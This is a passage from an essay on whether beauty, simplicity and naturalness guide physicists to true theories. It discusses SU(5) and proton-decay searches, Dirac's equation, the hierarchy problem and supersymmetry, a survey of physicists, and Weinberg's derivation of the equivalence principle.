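Gell-Mann's symmetry is a less obvious case, because it led physicists to quarks without being fundamental. Weinberg recalls in *The making of the Standard Model* that it was only approximate, even for the strong force, which puzzled physicists who thought symmetries expressed nature's simplicity at the deepest level. They later understood the symmetry as a consequence of the small masses of the three lightest quarks.

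Physicists usually notice elegance only after they have worked out a theory's consequences, and they can mistake flexibility for richness. Supersymmetry seemed to solve several problems at once, but only for suitable values of its parameters, which can number 105. A theory with that many adjustable parameters would probably fit several facts even if it were false.

### SU(5) and the lifetime of the proton

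In *Unity of All Elementary-Particle Forces* (1974), Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow conjectured that the strong, weak and electromagnetic forces come from a single interaction with the gauge group SU(5). They considered the scheme's uniqueness and simplicity reason enough to take it seriously.

If one lists right-handed particles as left-handed antiparticles, the 15 quarks and leptons of one generation fit into a set of five and a set of ten. The set of five contains the anti-down quark in three colours, the electron and the neutrino. SU(5) requires the electric charges in this set to add up to zero:

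$$3\,Q_{\bar d}+Q_e+Q_\nu=0$$

Since the neutrino is neutral, the anti-down quark must have exactly one third of the positron's charge. Each charge in the set of ten is the sum of two charges from the antiparticles of the first set. Two down quarks give −2/3, the charge of an anti-up quark, and a down quark and a positron give 2/3, the charge of an up quark. The anomaly conditions nearly fix these ratios too, but leave one number free if there is a right-handed neutrino. SU(5) removes that freedom, because a right-handed neutrino would belong to neither set and would have to be neutral.

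SU(5) has 24 force carriers. Twelve are already known, and the other twelve, the X and Y bosons, can turn quarks into leptons. Two up quarks in a proton can combine into an X boson, which turns into a positron and an anti-down quark. The antiquark then joins the proton's remaining down quark to form a neutral pion.

The decay rate follows from the same reasoning as in Fermi's theory. The amplitude is proportional to α₅/*M*X², where α₅ is the strength of the unified force and *M*X is the mass of the X boson. Squaring the amplitude and using the proton's mass *m*p to supply the right units gives the estimate in *Proton Decay*:

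$$\tau\sim\frac{M_X^4}{\alpha_5^2\,m_p^5}$$

*M*X should be close to the energy at which the three forces become equally strong. If *M*X is 5 × 10¹⁴ GeV and α₅ is 1/40, the proton's lifetime is about 3 × 10³⁰ years. Doubling *M*X multiplies the lifetime by 16, so published predictions varied. *Proton decay and grand unification* (2009) mentions a prediction of about 10³⁰ years, and *With Neutrino Masses Revealed, Proton Decay is the Missing Link* gives a conservative maximum of 6 to 10 × 10³¹ years.

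Because decays are random, physicists can test such a lifetime by watching many protons instead of waiting for one to decay. *Search for proton decay into e0 in the IMB 3 detector* describes a search using 3,300 tonnes of water, which contains about 10³³ protons. If the lifetime were 10³⁰ years, about a thousand would decay each year.

An early search by Cherry, Deakyne and colleagues, described in *Experimental test of Baryon conservation*, used 300 tons of water in a gold mine. Assuming SU(5), they found that the lifetime must exceed 1.5 to 3 × 10³⁰ years, which was not enough to exclude the theory. In the 1980s the much larger IMB detector near Cleveland set a lower limit of 1.1 × 10³² years for decay into a positron and a neutral pion. *A Experimental Limit on Proton Decay* reports this limit and describes it as incompatible with minimal SU(5), the simplest version of the theory.

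Super-Kamiokande, a 50,000-tonne water detector in Japan, has since raised the limit much further. Shiozawa, Viren and colleagues, in *Search for Proton Decay via p→e+π0 in a Large Water Cherenkov Detector*, set it at 1.6 × 10³³ years. The latest limit for this decay, from *Search for proton decay via p→e+π0 and p→μ+π0* (2020), is 2.4 × 10³⁴ years at 90 per cent confidence, 240 times the top of the conservative range. Abe, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *Search for proton decay via p→e+π0π0 and p→μ+π0π0*, looked for decays that produce two pions. They found one candidate for each decay, no more than expected from background, and set a limit of 7.2 × 10³³ years for the decay that produces a positron.

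*Proton decay and grand unification* points out two other problems with minimal SU(5): the three force strengths do not meet at one energy, and the theory leaves neutrinos massless. It therefore calls the theory "not even consistent", but both problems are conflicts with measurement. The theory's anomalies cancel and it is renormalizable, so it satisfies the consistency constraints that helped physicists build the Standard Model, and only experiment could show that it was wrong.

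### What made SU(5) attractive

SU(5) was appealing partly for what it could explain. Following the philosopher Kian Salimkhani, Branahl gives two physical reasons to want unification. It explains why charges come in fixed ratios, and it determines the weak mixing angle, which relates the strengths of the weak and electromagnetic forces. In the Standard Model, that angle has to be measured. Minimal SU(5)'s prediction was only approximately right, and according to *Supersymmetry and Grand Unification*, the discrepancy is enough to rule out the simplest unified theories.

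The aesthetic appeal of SU(5) was that it had one group and one force instead of three. It is less simple than the Standard Model when measured by the number of objects, because it has twice as many force carriers and its Higgs fields have 34 components instead of four.

The explanatory successes do not support SU(5) in particular. *Fifty years of Yang-Mills Theories* describes an alternative built from three copies of SU(3), which had "all the virtues of SU(5)" but no proton decay through force carriers. More complicated versions of SU(5) have not been ruled out either. *Upper Bound on the Proton Lifetime and the Minimal Non-SUSY Grand Unified* presents one with an additional set of Higgs fields that allows proton lifetimes of up to 1.4 × 10³⁶ years. In supersymmetric versions, *M*X is about 10¹⁶ GeV, which makes decay into a positron and a pion far too slow for present detectors to observe.

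Simplicity did make minimal SU(5) easier to test. The theory had so little freedom that experimenters could refute it within about a decade, while its more complicated successors are much harder to exclude. Branahl, unlike Hossenfelder, considers the search for a unified theory legitimate as long as the candidates make testable predictions.

### Dirac's equation of 1928

Defenders of beauty as a guide often cite Paul Dirac. The philosopher Nicholas Maxwell (2004), in *Comprehensibility rather than Beauty*, refers to Dirac's claim that beautiful equations matter more than agreement with experiment. Dirac's equation for the electron is the most famous case where this attitude seems to have worked.

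Schrödinger's equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, comes from taking the Newtonian formula for a moving particle's energy, *E* = *p*²/2*m*, and replacing *E* with a rate of change in time and the momentum *p* with a rate of change in space. In relativity the formula is *E*² = *p*² + *m*², and the same replacement gives the Klein-Gordon equation, which several physicists wrote down in 1926. Because *E* is squared, this equation contains a second derivative in time, so the quantity that should be the probability of finding the particle at a given place can be negative.

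Dirac wanted an equation with only a first derivative in time, which would avoid this. Since relativity treats space and time alike, the derivatives in space had to be first derivatives too. So he looked for coefficients *A* and *B* such that

$$E=A_xp_x+A_yp_y+A_zp_z+Bm$$

gives *E*² = *p*² + *m*² when squared. Each coefficient must square to one, and cross terms such as (*A*x*A*y + *A*y*A*x)*p*x*p*y must vanish. No ordinary numbers do this, but matrices do, and the smallest that work have four rows and four columns. The electron's wave therefore has four components.

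The components of the wave function in Dirac's equation account for the electron's two spin states, which physicists had previously added as a separate assumption. The equation also gives the electron a g-factor, a measure of its magnetism, of exactly 2, which loop corrections in quantum electrodynamics later changed slightly. Some of its solutions have negative energy. Dirac eventually took these to imply that the electron has an antiparticle, the positron, which Carl Anderson found in 1932.

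Most of this derivation comes from the conflict between quantum mechanics and relativity, though taste played a smaller part. Dirac later recalled finding the crucial step while playing with the mathematics of spin, and he chose the simplest way for the electron to interact with light. Relativity and gauge symmetry also allow an extra magnetic interaction, which Weinberg later excluded by requiring renormalizability.

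But the conflict did not determine Dirac's equation either. In 1934 Wolfgang Pauli and Victor Weisskopf showed that the Klein-Gordon equation is acceptable if it describes a quantum field instead of a single particle, because the quantity that can be negative is then electric charge. The Klein-Gordon equation applies to particles without spin, such as pions. Dirac's argument against it assumed that it had to describe a single particle, which physicists later gave up, and his own equation also needed field theory to make sense of its negative energies.

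Measurements of the electron's spin and of the light that hydrogen emits favoured Dirac's equation over the Klein-Gordon equation. Physicists could hardly have chosen between them by beauty, since they admired both for their simple form, as Branahl notes, and the Klein-Gordon equation is simpler in one respect because it has only one component.

Dirac's later judgments were less successful. According to McAllister, Dirac would have kept general relativity even if a well-confirmed observation had contradicted it. He also told Freeman Dyson in 1950 that he might have believed the new quantum electrodynamics if it "had not been so ugly". The theory went on to pass some of the most precise tests in physics.

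### Why successful theories come to look beautiful

McAllister explains scientists' sense of beauty without assuming that beauty is a sign of truth. In what he calls the aesthetic induction, a scientific community weights each aesthetic property in proportion to the success of the current and recent theories that have it. If theories with a certain kind of symmetry predict well, scientists come to find that symmetry attractive and expect it in future theories, usually without noticing.

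His example is the nineteenth-century taste for mechanical models. Mechanical accounts of heat and fluid flow had worked well, and by 1884 Lord Kelvin was treating the ability to build such a model as the test of understanding a subject. James Clerk Maxwell had modelled electromagnetism with wheels and vortices. As physicists discovered more electromagnetic effects, the models became unmanageable. Maxwell and others turned to theories that treated the fields as basic, and the preference faded.

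In this account, scientists' taste lags behind the evidence because it depends on the past success of a whole group of theories. A successful theory of a new kind may therefore look ugly until scientists have seen enough of its successes. The account also fits the appeal of SU(5), which Georgi and Glashow proposed shortly after gauge symmetry had succeeded in describing the weak force.

McAllister explains the preference for internal consistency differently. He thinks scientists value it because it is part of what they mean by an adequate theory, so they need no record of past successes to justify it.

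McAllister thinks that symmetry in nature does not make symmetric theories more likely to be true. A correct theory of snowflakes would describe their sixfold symmetry but need not have such symmetry itself. Physicists also often know of a symmetry in nature only through the theory they are trying to judge.

His defence of the aesthetic induction is pragmatic. If some aesthetic properties correlate with success, learning from past theories is at least as likely to find them as any other method. If none do, no method will find them, and he argues that nothing is lost by trying. But he sees "little evidence" that scientists have found such a property in any field. If they had, he argues, the benefits of choosing theories by it would be much more obvious.

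The claim that nothing is lost is doubtful. By McAllister's own account, established tastes make scientists resist new kinds of theory, and the demand for mechanical models became a burden. The induction also needs new successes and failures to correct it, but particle physicists have had few successes beyond the Standard Model, and a null result often excludes only some versions of a proposal. They may therefore keep a mistaken preference for decades.

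Maxwell argues that scientists cannot do without such preferences. Suppose someone proposes that gravity obeys Newton's law until midnight tonight and a different law afterwards. This theory fits existing data as well as Newton's does, and one can invent infinitely many others like it. Scientists ignore them all, so in Maxwell's view they already assume that the universe is not arbitrary in this way. His argument justifies some preference for unity, but the Standard Model has no arbitrary exceptions like this. Maxwell also assumes that a single unified theory underlies all of physics, though he acknowledges that more specific assumptions are more likely to be false.

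### Beauty as a source of ideas

In *Has elegance betrayed physics?*, a review of Hossenfelder's book on the subject, Wilczek (2018) replies that physics needs more beautiful ideas. He points out that symmetry helped physicists discover the Standard Model and that ideas from topology, the mathematics of properties that shapes keep when stretched, have been fruitful in the study of materials. These examples support beauty as a source of hypotheses, but they are weaker evidence that a beautiful hypothesis is likely to be true, because they don't include the beautiful ideas that failed.

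Wilczek regards proton decay as a real possibility and counts small neutrino masses as a successful prediction of a unified theory. Minimal SU(5) did not predict them, but theories based on SO(10) include a right-handed neutrino, which can account for them.

A preference can also be useful when the theory it favours is wrong. Interest in unified theories led physicists to build large underground detectors to look for proton decay. The detectors have not found it, but in 1987 two of them, IMB and Kamiokande in Japan, recorded neutrinos from an exploding star. In 1998 Super-Kamiokande provided evidence that neutrinos change type.

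## Naturalness, between consistency and taste

Naturalness, the demand that a theory not rely on delicate cancellations, has guided the search for physics beyond the Standard Model at least as much as simplicity or elegance. Dijkstra (2018), in *Naturalness as a reasonable scientific principle in fundamental physics*, quotes the theorist Gian Giudice, who summed up what had driven that search for several decades in one word, naturalness. Unlike elegance, naturalness can be quantified, and it seemed to show that the LHC would find more than a Higgs boson.

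### The top quark and the Higgs mass

A Higgs boson can briefly turn into a top quark and its antiquark, which annihilate back into a Higgs boson. Each end of this loop contributes a factor *y*t, the strength of the top quark's coupling to the Higgs field, which is close to 1. The two quark lines each contribute roughly 1/*p*, where *p* is the momentum running around the loop. Integrating 1/*p*² over all four components of *p* gives a result that grows as Λ², the square of the cutoff. With the numerical factors, the correction to the squared Higgs mass is

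$$\delta m_h^2\simeq-\frac{3y_t^2}{4\pi^2}\,\Lambda^2$$

*A top-squark hunter's guide* (2016) gives this coefficient in a formula that also includes the smaller loops of W, Z and Higgs bosons. Here, *m*h is the physical mass of 125 GeV, Λ is a sharp upper limit on the loop momentum, *y*t is 1, and the smaller loops are left out. The observed squared mass, about 1.6 × 10⁴ GeV², is the sum of this correction and a "bare" term *m*₀², whose value the theory does not fix.

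| Cutoff | Correction from the top quark | Required cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 TeV | −7.6 × 10⁴ GeV² | 1 part in 5 |
| 5 TeV | −1.9 × 10⁶ GeV² | 1 part in 120 |
| 10 TeV | −7.6 × 10⁶ GeV² | 1 part in 490 |
| 1.2 × 10¹⁹ GeV (Planck energy) | −1.1 × 10³⁷ GeV² | 1 part in 7 × 10³² |

Other conventions change these figures somewhat. *Lectures on LHC Physics* (2009) uses a coefficient half as large, which makes the cancellation at 10 TeV one part in 240. *LHC Phenomenology* (2011) uses the smaller definition of the Planck energy, about 10¹⁸ GeV, and finds that the two terms must cancel to 31 decimal places. Physicists call the need for such precise cancellation the hierarchy problem.

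The Planck-scale figure is the less reliable of the two, because the couplings change with energy and the smaller loops partly offset the top quark's. Hamada, Kawai and Oda (2012), in *Bare Higgs mass at Planck scale*, found that the bare mass vanishes for a cutoff near 10²³ GeV, or near the Planck energy if the top quark's mass is 170 GeV instead of 173. But the cutoff would have to take that particular value, which would itself be a coincidence unless something explained it.

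The Λ² term also depends on the method of calculation. Dimensional regularization, a common technique, sets such terms to zero, and *The Practice of Naturalness* (Borrelli and Castellani, 2019) quotes Veltman's 1981 remark that "a naive person" could conclude that they don't exist. The difficulty returns if an undiscovered particle of large mass *M* couples to the Higgs field, because its loops contribute an amount proportional to *M*² whichever method is used. The hierarchy problem therefore depends on there being heavy physics that affects the Higgs boson. Gravity makes such physics likely, but nobody knows what it is.

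### Two definitions of naturalness

In 1988, Riccardo Barbieri and Giudice measured fine-tuning by how strongly an observable quantity *O* responds to the theory's fundamental parameters *a*ᵢ:

$$\Delta=\max_i\left|\frac{\partial\ln O}{\partial\ln a_i}\right|$$

If Δ is 10, changing a parameter by 1 per cent changes the observable by about 10 per cent. According to *Naturalness and Naturalness Criteria* (2018), they took about 10 as the limit of what is natural. For the Higgs boson, *O* is *m*h² and the parameter is *m*₀². With a cutoff of 10 TeV, Δ is about 490, so raising *m*₀² by 1 per cent would make the squared Higgs mass nearly six times as large.

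The measure can misfire. The proton's mass comes mostly from the strong force, and in the simplest approximation it is

$$m_p\sim M_P\,e^{-2\pi/(b\,\alpha_s)}$$

where α*s* is the strength of that force at the Planck energy and *b* is a number that depends on the quarks. The sensitivity of *m*p to α*s* is then ln(*M*P/*m*p), or about 44. By the standard of 10, the proton is unnatural, although nothing cancels and physicists usually cite its mass as a model of how a small number can arise. Dijkstra counts this as a failure of the measure.

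't Hooft proposed a different criterion around 1980, under which a parameter may be very small only if setting it to zero would give the theory more symmetry. The electron's mass passes. Without it, one could shift the phases of the left-handed and right-handed electron independently, so any correction to the mass must be proportional to the mass itself. In quantum electrodynamics the correction is

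$$\delta m_e\simeq\frac{3\alpha}{2\pi}\,m_e\ln\frac{\Lambda}{m_e}$$

which is only about 18 per cent of the mass even if Λ is the Planck energy. As *The Top Quark* (2015) explains, gauge symmetry protects the force carriers in a similar way, but no symmetry of the Standard Model protects the Higgs boson.

### Why no contradiction arises

An unnatural theory still gives finite and definite predictions. A physicist who chooses a cutoff of 10 TeV sets *m*₀² so that the total comes to (125 GeV)². Another who chooses 20 TeV needs an *m*₀² about four times as large. Both use the same measured mass in the formulas for W scattering or Higgs decay and get the same answers, apart from effects that shrink as the cutoff rises. No experiment measures *m*₀² separately. Probabilities still add up to one, and gauge anomalies still cancel. Mättig and Stöltzner describe the theory as "completely consistent"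 once physicists have adjusted *m*₀².

So naturalness is not a consistency constraint. Dijkstra cites the physicist Christof Wetterich, who went further in 1984. Wetterich thought it unimportant whether a particular method of calculation needs finely tuned bare parameters. This seems right for the bare mass in a theory with an arbitrary cutoff. It is less convincing if a deeper theory predicts *m*₀², because the cancellation would then be between two physical effects, and someone might want to explain it.

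### Insulating low energies from high ones

Physics has progressed partly because one can usually describe a phenomenon without knowing what happens at much smaller distances. Chemists, for example, do not need to know the mass of the top quark. Dijkstra calls the expectation that this will hold the autonomy of scales, and argues that it is what naturalness originally meant.

The Higgs boson is an exception because of the dimension of its mass term. The effects of interactions with dimension above four shrink as the energy *M* of the unknown physics rises. The Higgs mass term contains only two Higgs fields, so its dimension is two, and the influence of heavy physics on it grows as *M*².

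The decoupling theorem does not guarantee autonomy, though physicists sometimes claim it does. It shows that, under certain conditions, heavy particles affect low-energy physics only through small corrections and through changes in the constants of the low-energy theory, but it does not limit the size of those changes. Dijkstra therefore treats naturalness as an additional assumption, which he thinks is reasonable because effective theories have worked so well.

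Dijkstra's argument that naturalness is necessary is weaker. He maintains that effective theories need it to keep their predictive power, but the Standard Model predicts well once physicists have measured the Higgs mass. Without naturalness, they would lose the ability to derive that mass from a deeper theory without knowing its constants to dozens of digits. Dijkstra concedes that nobody has found a compelling reason why nature's scales must be separate, and he points out that they are not separate in classical chaotic systems.

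### The charm quark's mass

The best evidence for naturalness is an estimate that Mary K. Gaillard and Benjamin Lee made in 1974. It concerns neutral kaons, particles made of a down quark and a strange antiquark or the reverse. A neutral kaon can turn into its antiparticle through a loop containing two W bosons. As a result, there are two kinds of neutral kaon, *K*L and *K*S, with slightly different masses. For a theory with only the up, down and strange quarks, *Naturalness* (2022) gives

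$$\frac{m_{K_L}-m_{K_S}}{m_K}\simeq\frac{G_F^2f_K^2\sin^2\theta_C\cos^2\theta_C}{16\pi^2}\,\Lambda^2$$

Here *f*K is a constant known from kaon decay, about 0.16 GeV, and θC, about 13 degrees, describes how the weak force mixes down and strange quarks. The measured value of the left-hand side is 7 × 10⁻¹⁵, and the loop contribution exceeds this unless Λ is below about 3 GeV. Either new physics had to appear below that energy, or another contribution had to cancel the loop.

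The new physics was the charm quark. *The GIM Mechanism* (2013) explains that every loop containing an up quark has a counterpart containing a charm quark, with a coupling of opposite sign. The loops would cancel if the two quarks had equal masses. Because the masses differ, the difference of their squares takes the place of Λ². In 1974, Gaillard and Lee estimated a charm mass of about 1.5 GeV, and experimenters found the quark later that year, with a mass near 1.2 GeV.

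They were not quite the first. *The Arrival of Charm* reports that the 1970 paper proposing the cancellation already implied an upper limit of about 2 GeV. In *Probing New Physics*, Gaillard recalls that two Soviet physicists had partly anticipated the calculation. She also recalls that she and Lee neglected colour, and that they worried about their low value because nobody seemed to have seen such a light quark. The close agreement was partly luck. *Just a Taste* (2017) estimates that a more careful version of the same calculation allows anything from 0.5 to 10 GeV, and *Kaon and Charm Physics* also warns against taking the calculation's accuracy too seriously.

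Even so, the calculation correctly showed that the new quark was within reach of existing accelerators. It relied on naturalness in one respect, by assuming that no unrelated contribution cancelled most of the loop. If Gaillard and Lee had allowed a cancellation of one part in ten, the charm quark could have weighed almost 5 GeV. But they also had a measured quantity for the loop to reproduce, and a specific particle that had known couplings and had been proposed for independent reasons. The Higgs argument has no such particle, so it gives much less guidance.

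*Naturalness* gives pions as a second case in favour of the principle. A charged pion is slightly heavier than a neutral one, and if electromagnetic loops account for the difference, they must stop growing at about 850 MeV. The ρ meson, at about 770 MeV, fits this well, though physicists had found it before anyone framed the argument in these terms. Dijkstra also lists a serious failure, the energy density of empty space. Particle loops should make it enormous, but the observed value would be natural only if new physics cut them off at a few thousandths of an electronvolt, far below energies physicists understand well.

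### Odds without a distribution

Calling a cancellation of one part in 490 improbable requires a probability distribution for *m*₀². If *m*₀² were equally likely to take any value between zero and twice the size of the top-quark correction, the chance of a squared Higgs mass as close to zero as the observed one would be about 0.2 per cent. A distribution concentrated near the required value would make the same outcome unremarkable. Physicists have observed only one set of constants, so they cannot check which distribution is right, or whether the constants could have been different.

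Greg Anderson and Diego Castaño faced this problem in the 1990s when they proposed an alternative to the Barbieri-Giudice measure. They divided the sensitivity at the observed parameters by its average over a range of possible values. Their measure does not wrongly count the proton's mass as fine-tuned, because that mass is equally sensitive over the whole range. But the average requires a choice of range and weighting, which they acknowledged "introduces an element of arbitrariness".

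String theory might provide a distribution, if its vast number of solutions describe universes that exist. Leonard Susskind proposed in 2004 that a property is natural if it is common among the solutions that allow observers. He judged by that standard that supersymmetry at accessible energies "appears to be unnatural", although the older standard had been the main reason to expect it. Changing the distribution can therefore reverse a judgment about whether a property is natural.

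Dijkstra responds by keeping the autonomy of scales and giving up on measuring it. In his view, Hossenfelder's charge that naturalness is ill-defined applies mainly to its statistical versions. This protects the idea from her objection, but without a number, experimenters cannot use it to decide at what energy to look.

### Supersymmetry at the LHC

Supersymmetry was the most popular proposed solution. It gives the top quark partners without spin, called top squarks, whose loops have the opposite sign and cancel the Λ² term exactly. What remains depends on the top squark's mass, much as the kaon calculation depends on the charm quark's. If the two top squarks have a common mass *m*t̃, the leading estimate is

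$$\delta m_h^2\simeq-\frac{3y_t^2}{2\pi^2}\,m_{\tilde t}^2\,\ln\frac{\Lambda}{m_{\tilde t}}$$

where Λ is now the energy at which the superpartners acquire their masses. If Λ is 10 TeV and the cancellation is to be no worse than one part in ten, top squarks should weigh less than about 600 GeV.

Using their measure, Barbieri and Giudice predicted that the lightest superpartner would have a mass around 100 to 200 GeV, perhaps light enough for LEP, the collider that CERN was about to start. Neither LEP nor the LHC has found any superpartners. Using LHC collisions recorded between 2015 and 2018, ATLAS and CMS excluded top squarks up to roughly 1.2 TeV and gluinos, the partners of the gluons, up to roughly 2.2 TeV. These limits apply to simple decays that end in a much lighter particle, and they weaken considerably when the superpartners have similar masses. A top squark at 1.2 TeV requires a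 cancellation of about one part in 30 if Λ is 10 TeV, and about one in 400 if Λ is 10¹⁶ GeV.

The mass of the Higgs boson gave supersymmetry some support. The simplest supersymmetric version of the Standard Model requires a Higgs boson lighter than about 130 GeV, and a theorist whom Mättig and Stöltzner interviewed said he would have abandoned his models if it had weighed 140 or 150 GeV. However, without loop corrections, the simplest version makes the Higgs boson lighter than the Z boson, which has a mass of 91 GeV. Raising the Higgs mass to the observed 125 GeV usually requires heavy top squarks, which make the fine-tuning worse.

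Some defenders of naturalness have responded by accepting more tuning, but a standard they relax whenever an experiment reaches it cannot rule out a theory. After LEP's first run, Anderson and Castaño stopped requiring observable properties to be stable under small changes in the parameters and required only that they not be "unusually unstable", which allowed heavier superpartners. In 2013 the physicist Nathaniel Craig, quoted by Dijkstra, observed that the acceptable degree of tuning had drifted from about 10 towards 100, and that many would by then call 1,000 reasonable. Similarly, Mättig and Stöltzner see nothing to stop physicists from moving the expected energy of new physics from 1 TeV to 5 or 10.

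Others look for mechanisms the searches would have missed. *Reducing the Quadratic Divergence in the Higgs Mass Squared Without Top Partners* (2018), for example, tries to ease the tuning without a partner of the top quark. A third response is to accept that the Higgs mass is unnatural and explain it by selection, on the grounds that observers could not exist in universes where it was much larger. Giudice himself wrote in 2017 of a "post-naturalness era". Dijkstra suggests that unnatural constants may show that effective theories are failing, because physics at high and low energies is connected in ways these theories cannot describe.

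### Whether naturalness is aesthetic

The philosopher Alexei Grinbaum has argued that naturalness is an aesthetic criterion that owes its influence to the history and sociology of the field. Dijkstra replies that naturalness would be "utterly useless" if it were purely aesthetic, because he sees no logical connection between beauty and the laws of nature.

He illustrates this with Dirac's large numbers. Dirac noticed that the electric force between a proton and an electron is about 10⁴⁰ times their gravitational attraction, and that the age of the universe in atomic units is also about 10⁴⁰. He thought this too striking to be a coincidence and proposed that gravity weakens as the universe ages. Edward Teller objected in 1948 that gravity would then have been strong enough in the past to boil the Earth's oceans. In 1961 Robert Dicke found a simpler explanation. Physicists are made of elements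 such as carbon, which form in stars, so they can exist only after the first stars have burned out and before most stars have. A star's lifetime depends on the strength of gravity, so the two large numbers have to be similar whenever physicists exist.

The example supports Dijkstra's claim about beauty, but it also counts against naturalness in any form, since it shows that a suspicious number may need no new physics. Supersymmetry better supports his view that naturalness differs from taste. Porter Williams, another philosopher, observes that many physicists pursued it for the sake of naturalness while admitting that its realistic versions, which add over a hundred constants, were unattractive. This would be hard to explain if naturalness were just another name for beauty.

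### How a set of arguments became a principle

Borrelli and Castellani reread the 1971 paper by Kenneth Wilson that is usually cited as the origin of naturalness, and found no such principle in it. Wilson was trying to predict the strength of the strong force from how constants change with energy. In passing, he argued that light particles without spin should not exist unless a symmetry protects their masses. He treated this as a tentative result to be checked against observation, and later called it a blunder.

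Borrelli and Castellani date naturalness in its present sense to three papers from around 1980, which defined it differently. Susskind required observable properties to be stable under tiny changes in the fundamental parameters, 't Hooft required a symmetry for every small number, and Veltman required loop corrections to be no larger than the measured values. Each author used his definition to identify a problem in the Standard Model and discuss a possible solution. Susskind favoured a Higgs boson made of smaller particles, which was unnatural by 't Hooft's criterion. Hardly anyone minded the disagreement, because the vagueness let theorists with different models share a motivation. In Borrelli and Castellani's view, naturalness became a general principle only in retrospect, after the LHC's early results led physicists to ask whether there was a problem at all.

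This history weakens the argument from past success. If physicists in the 1970s were not applying a common principle, their correct predictions do not count as successes of that principle, especially when later authors chose which predictions to include. The history does not show that the individual arguments were bad, and the kaon calculation has to be judged on its own merits.

### What physicists answered in 2011 and 2012

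Mättig and Stöltzner's survey gives some idea of how much naturalness mattered to physicists at the time of the Higgs discovery. In August 2011 they emailed a questionnaire to about 15,000 people who had written papers in particle physics, and they sent a revised one in September 2012, two months after the discovery was announced. They received 1,435 and 903 replies, divided about equally between theorists and experimentalists, and also interviewed a few physicists each year. They asked respondents which model of new physics they preferred, regardless of what they expected the LHC to find, and then which criteria had guided that preference.

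| Criterion | Theorists, 2011 | Experimentalists, 2011 | Theorists, 2012 | Experimentalists, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the naturalness problem | 21% | 17% | 17% | 18% |
| Elegance | 22% | 18% | 20% | 17% |
| Simplicity | 16% | 20% | 12% | 10% |

The 2011 figures count first choices out of four ranked answers, while the 2012 figures combine up to three unranked answers, so small changes between the years mean little. In 2011, fewer than 10 per cent gave a better fit to the data, specific predictions or a dark matter candidate as their first choice. When asked for the Standard Model's worst flaws, physicists chose the Λ² corrections to the Higgs mass less often than the model's many parameters or its omission of gravity. The corrections accounted for 14 per cent of theorists' answers in 2011 and 15 per cent in 2012.

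Only 10 per cent of those contacted replied to the first questionnaire and 6 per cent to the second, and very few were doctoral students. The questionnaire listed terms such as naturalness and elegance as separate options without defining them. The answers show that respondents gave naturalness about as much weight as elegance, but not whether they regarded it as a matter of taste.

In the 2011 interviews, an experimentalist called naturalness "a matter of taste", while a theorist said he had come round to supersymmetry because it could control the quantum corrections. By autumn 2012, some theorists thought the discovery of the Higgs boson had made the naturalness problem more pressing, since a particle known to exist now had an unexplained mass. Another theorist, trained to take the problem seriously, wondered whether it was "just a fantasy of theoretical physicists".

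## How far consistency alone can single out a theory

Physicists usually use consistency to eliminate theories, and Weinberg hoped that it could eventually eliminate all but one. He called a theory rigid if any slight change would make it inconsistent. *The Final Theory of Physics* (2017) quotes his hope for a final theory with the beauty "of nothing being changeable, of logical rigidity". He also described such a theory as "logically isolated", a phrase that Sophie Ritson takes up in her history of the debates over string theory, *Constraints and Divergent Assessments of Fertility in Non-Empirical Physics*. If the final theory were isolated in this way, mathematics would explain why the world is not slightly different.

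A theory can be isolated, meaning that no slightly different theory is consistent, without being unique, because a very different theory might also be consistent. A theory's rigidity also depends on its premises. Branahl accepts inevitability only in a weak sense, in which the laws follow from certain principles that physicists postulate but cannot prove.

### Newton's exponent and Einstein's equations

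Newton's theory of gravity is not rigid. The force between two bodies falls with the square of the distance, but *When effective theories predict* (2011) points out that no symmetry demands this. Kant wrote in 1747 that God could have chosen an inverse-cube law instead. Newton argued for the inverse square from observation, because with any other exponent the planets' orbits would slowly rotate.

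Mercury's orbit rotates 43 arcseconds per century more than the pull of the other planets explains. If gravity falls with distance as 1/*r*²⁺ᵟ, a nearly circular orbit rotates by about πδ radians on each circuit. Mercury completes about 415 circuits per century, so a δ of 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ accounts for the excess. The astronomer Asaph Hall proposed this change in 1894. The Moon's motion later counted against it. However, a law with the exponent 2.00000016 is as mathematically consistent as Newton's.

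General relativity does not allow this kind of adjustment. In quantum terms, gravity comes from the exchange of gravitons, which are massless, and an exchanged massless particle contributes a factor of 1/*q*² to a diagram, where *q* is the momentum it carries. In three-dimensional space, this factor produces a force that falls with distance *r* as 1/*r*². Hall's law would need a factor of 1/*q*¹·⁹⁹⁹⁹⁹⁹⁸⁴, which no particle of definite mass provides. A theorist can add corrections that fall faster with distance, and general relativity has one that explains Mercury's orbit. A theorist can also give the graviton a mass, but according to *Challenges for Emergent Gravity* (2012), most models with massive gravitons contain ghosts.

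Weinberg nevertheless thought general relativity only "almost" inevitable. Einstein began with the equivalence principle, which treats gravity and the effects of inertia as the same thing. Weinberg wrote in *Einstein's Mistakes* (Physics Today) that this principle alone would allow field equations "of almost unlimited complexity". Einstein also assumed that his equations contained no rates of change above second order. In *Physics and History*, Weinberg (1998) calls this a technical assumption with no philosophical basis and says Einstein could equally have chosen fourth-order equations. Effective field theory later justified leaving out the higher-order terms, but only at long distances, so general relativity is rigid only there.

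### Deriving the equivalence principle

In *Photons and Gravitons in S-Matrix Theory*, Weinberg (1964) reversed Einstein's order, starting without the equivalence principle or even a field theory. According to *Topics in Asymptotic Symmetries and Infrared Effects* (2019), he needed only special relativity, the existence of massless spin-1 and spin-2 particles, and the fact that amplitudes become very large when an exchanged particle is close to being a real one.

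Take any reaction, and suppose that it also emits a graviton with a very small momentum *q*. Any incoming or outgoing particle can emit it. If the particle has momentum *p*ₙ, its line in the diagram contributes a factor 1/(*p*ₙ·*q*), which grows without limit as *q* shrinks. These diagrams therefore dominate. Together they multiply the amplitude of the original reaction by a constant times

$$\sum_n \eta_n f_n\,\frac{(p_n\cdot\epsilon)^2}{p_n\cdot q}$$

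Here *f*ₙ is the strength with which particle *n* couples to gravitons, ε describes the graviton's polarization, and η is +1 for outgoing particles and −1 for incoming ones.

Observers in relative motion can disagree about ε by a multiple of *q*. They must agree about probabilities, so this difference cannot affect the amplitude, and the sum has to vanish when *q* replaces one of the two factors of ε. The replacement cancels the denominator and leaves

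$$\sum_n \eta_n f_n\,p_n=0$$

The total of *f* times momentum must therefore be the same before and after the reaction. But total momentum is conserved too. If particles *A* and *B* bounce off each other, subtracting *f*B times the second law from the first gives

$$(f_A-f_B)\,p_A=(f_A-f_B)\,p_A'$$

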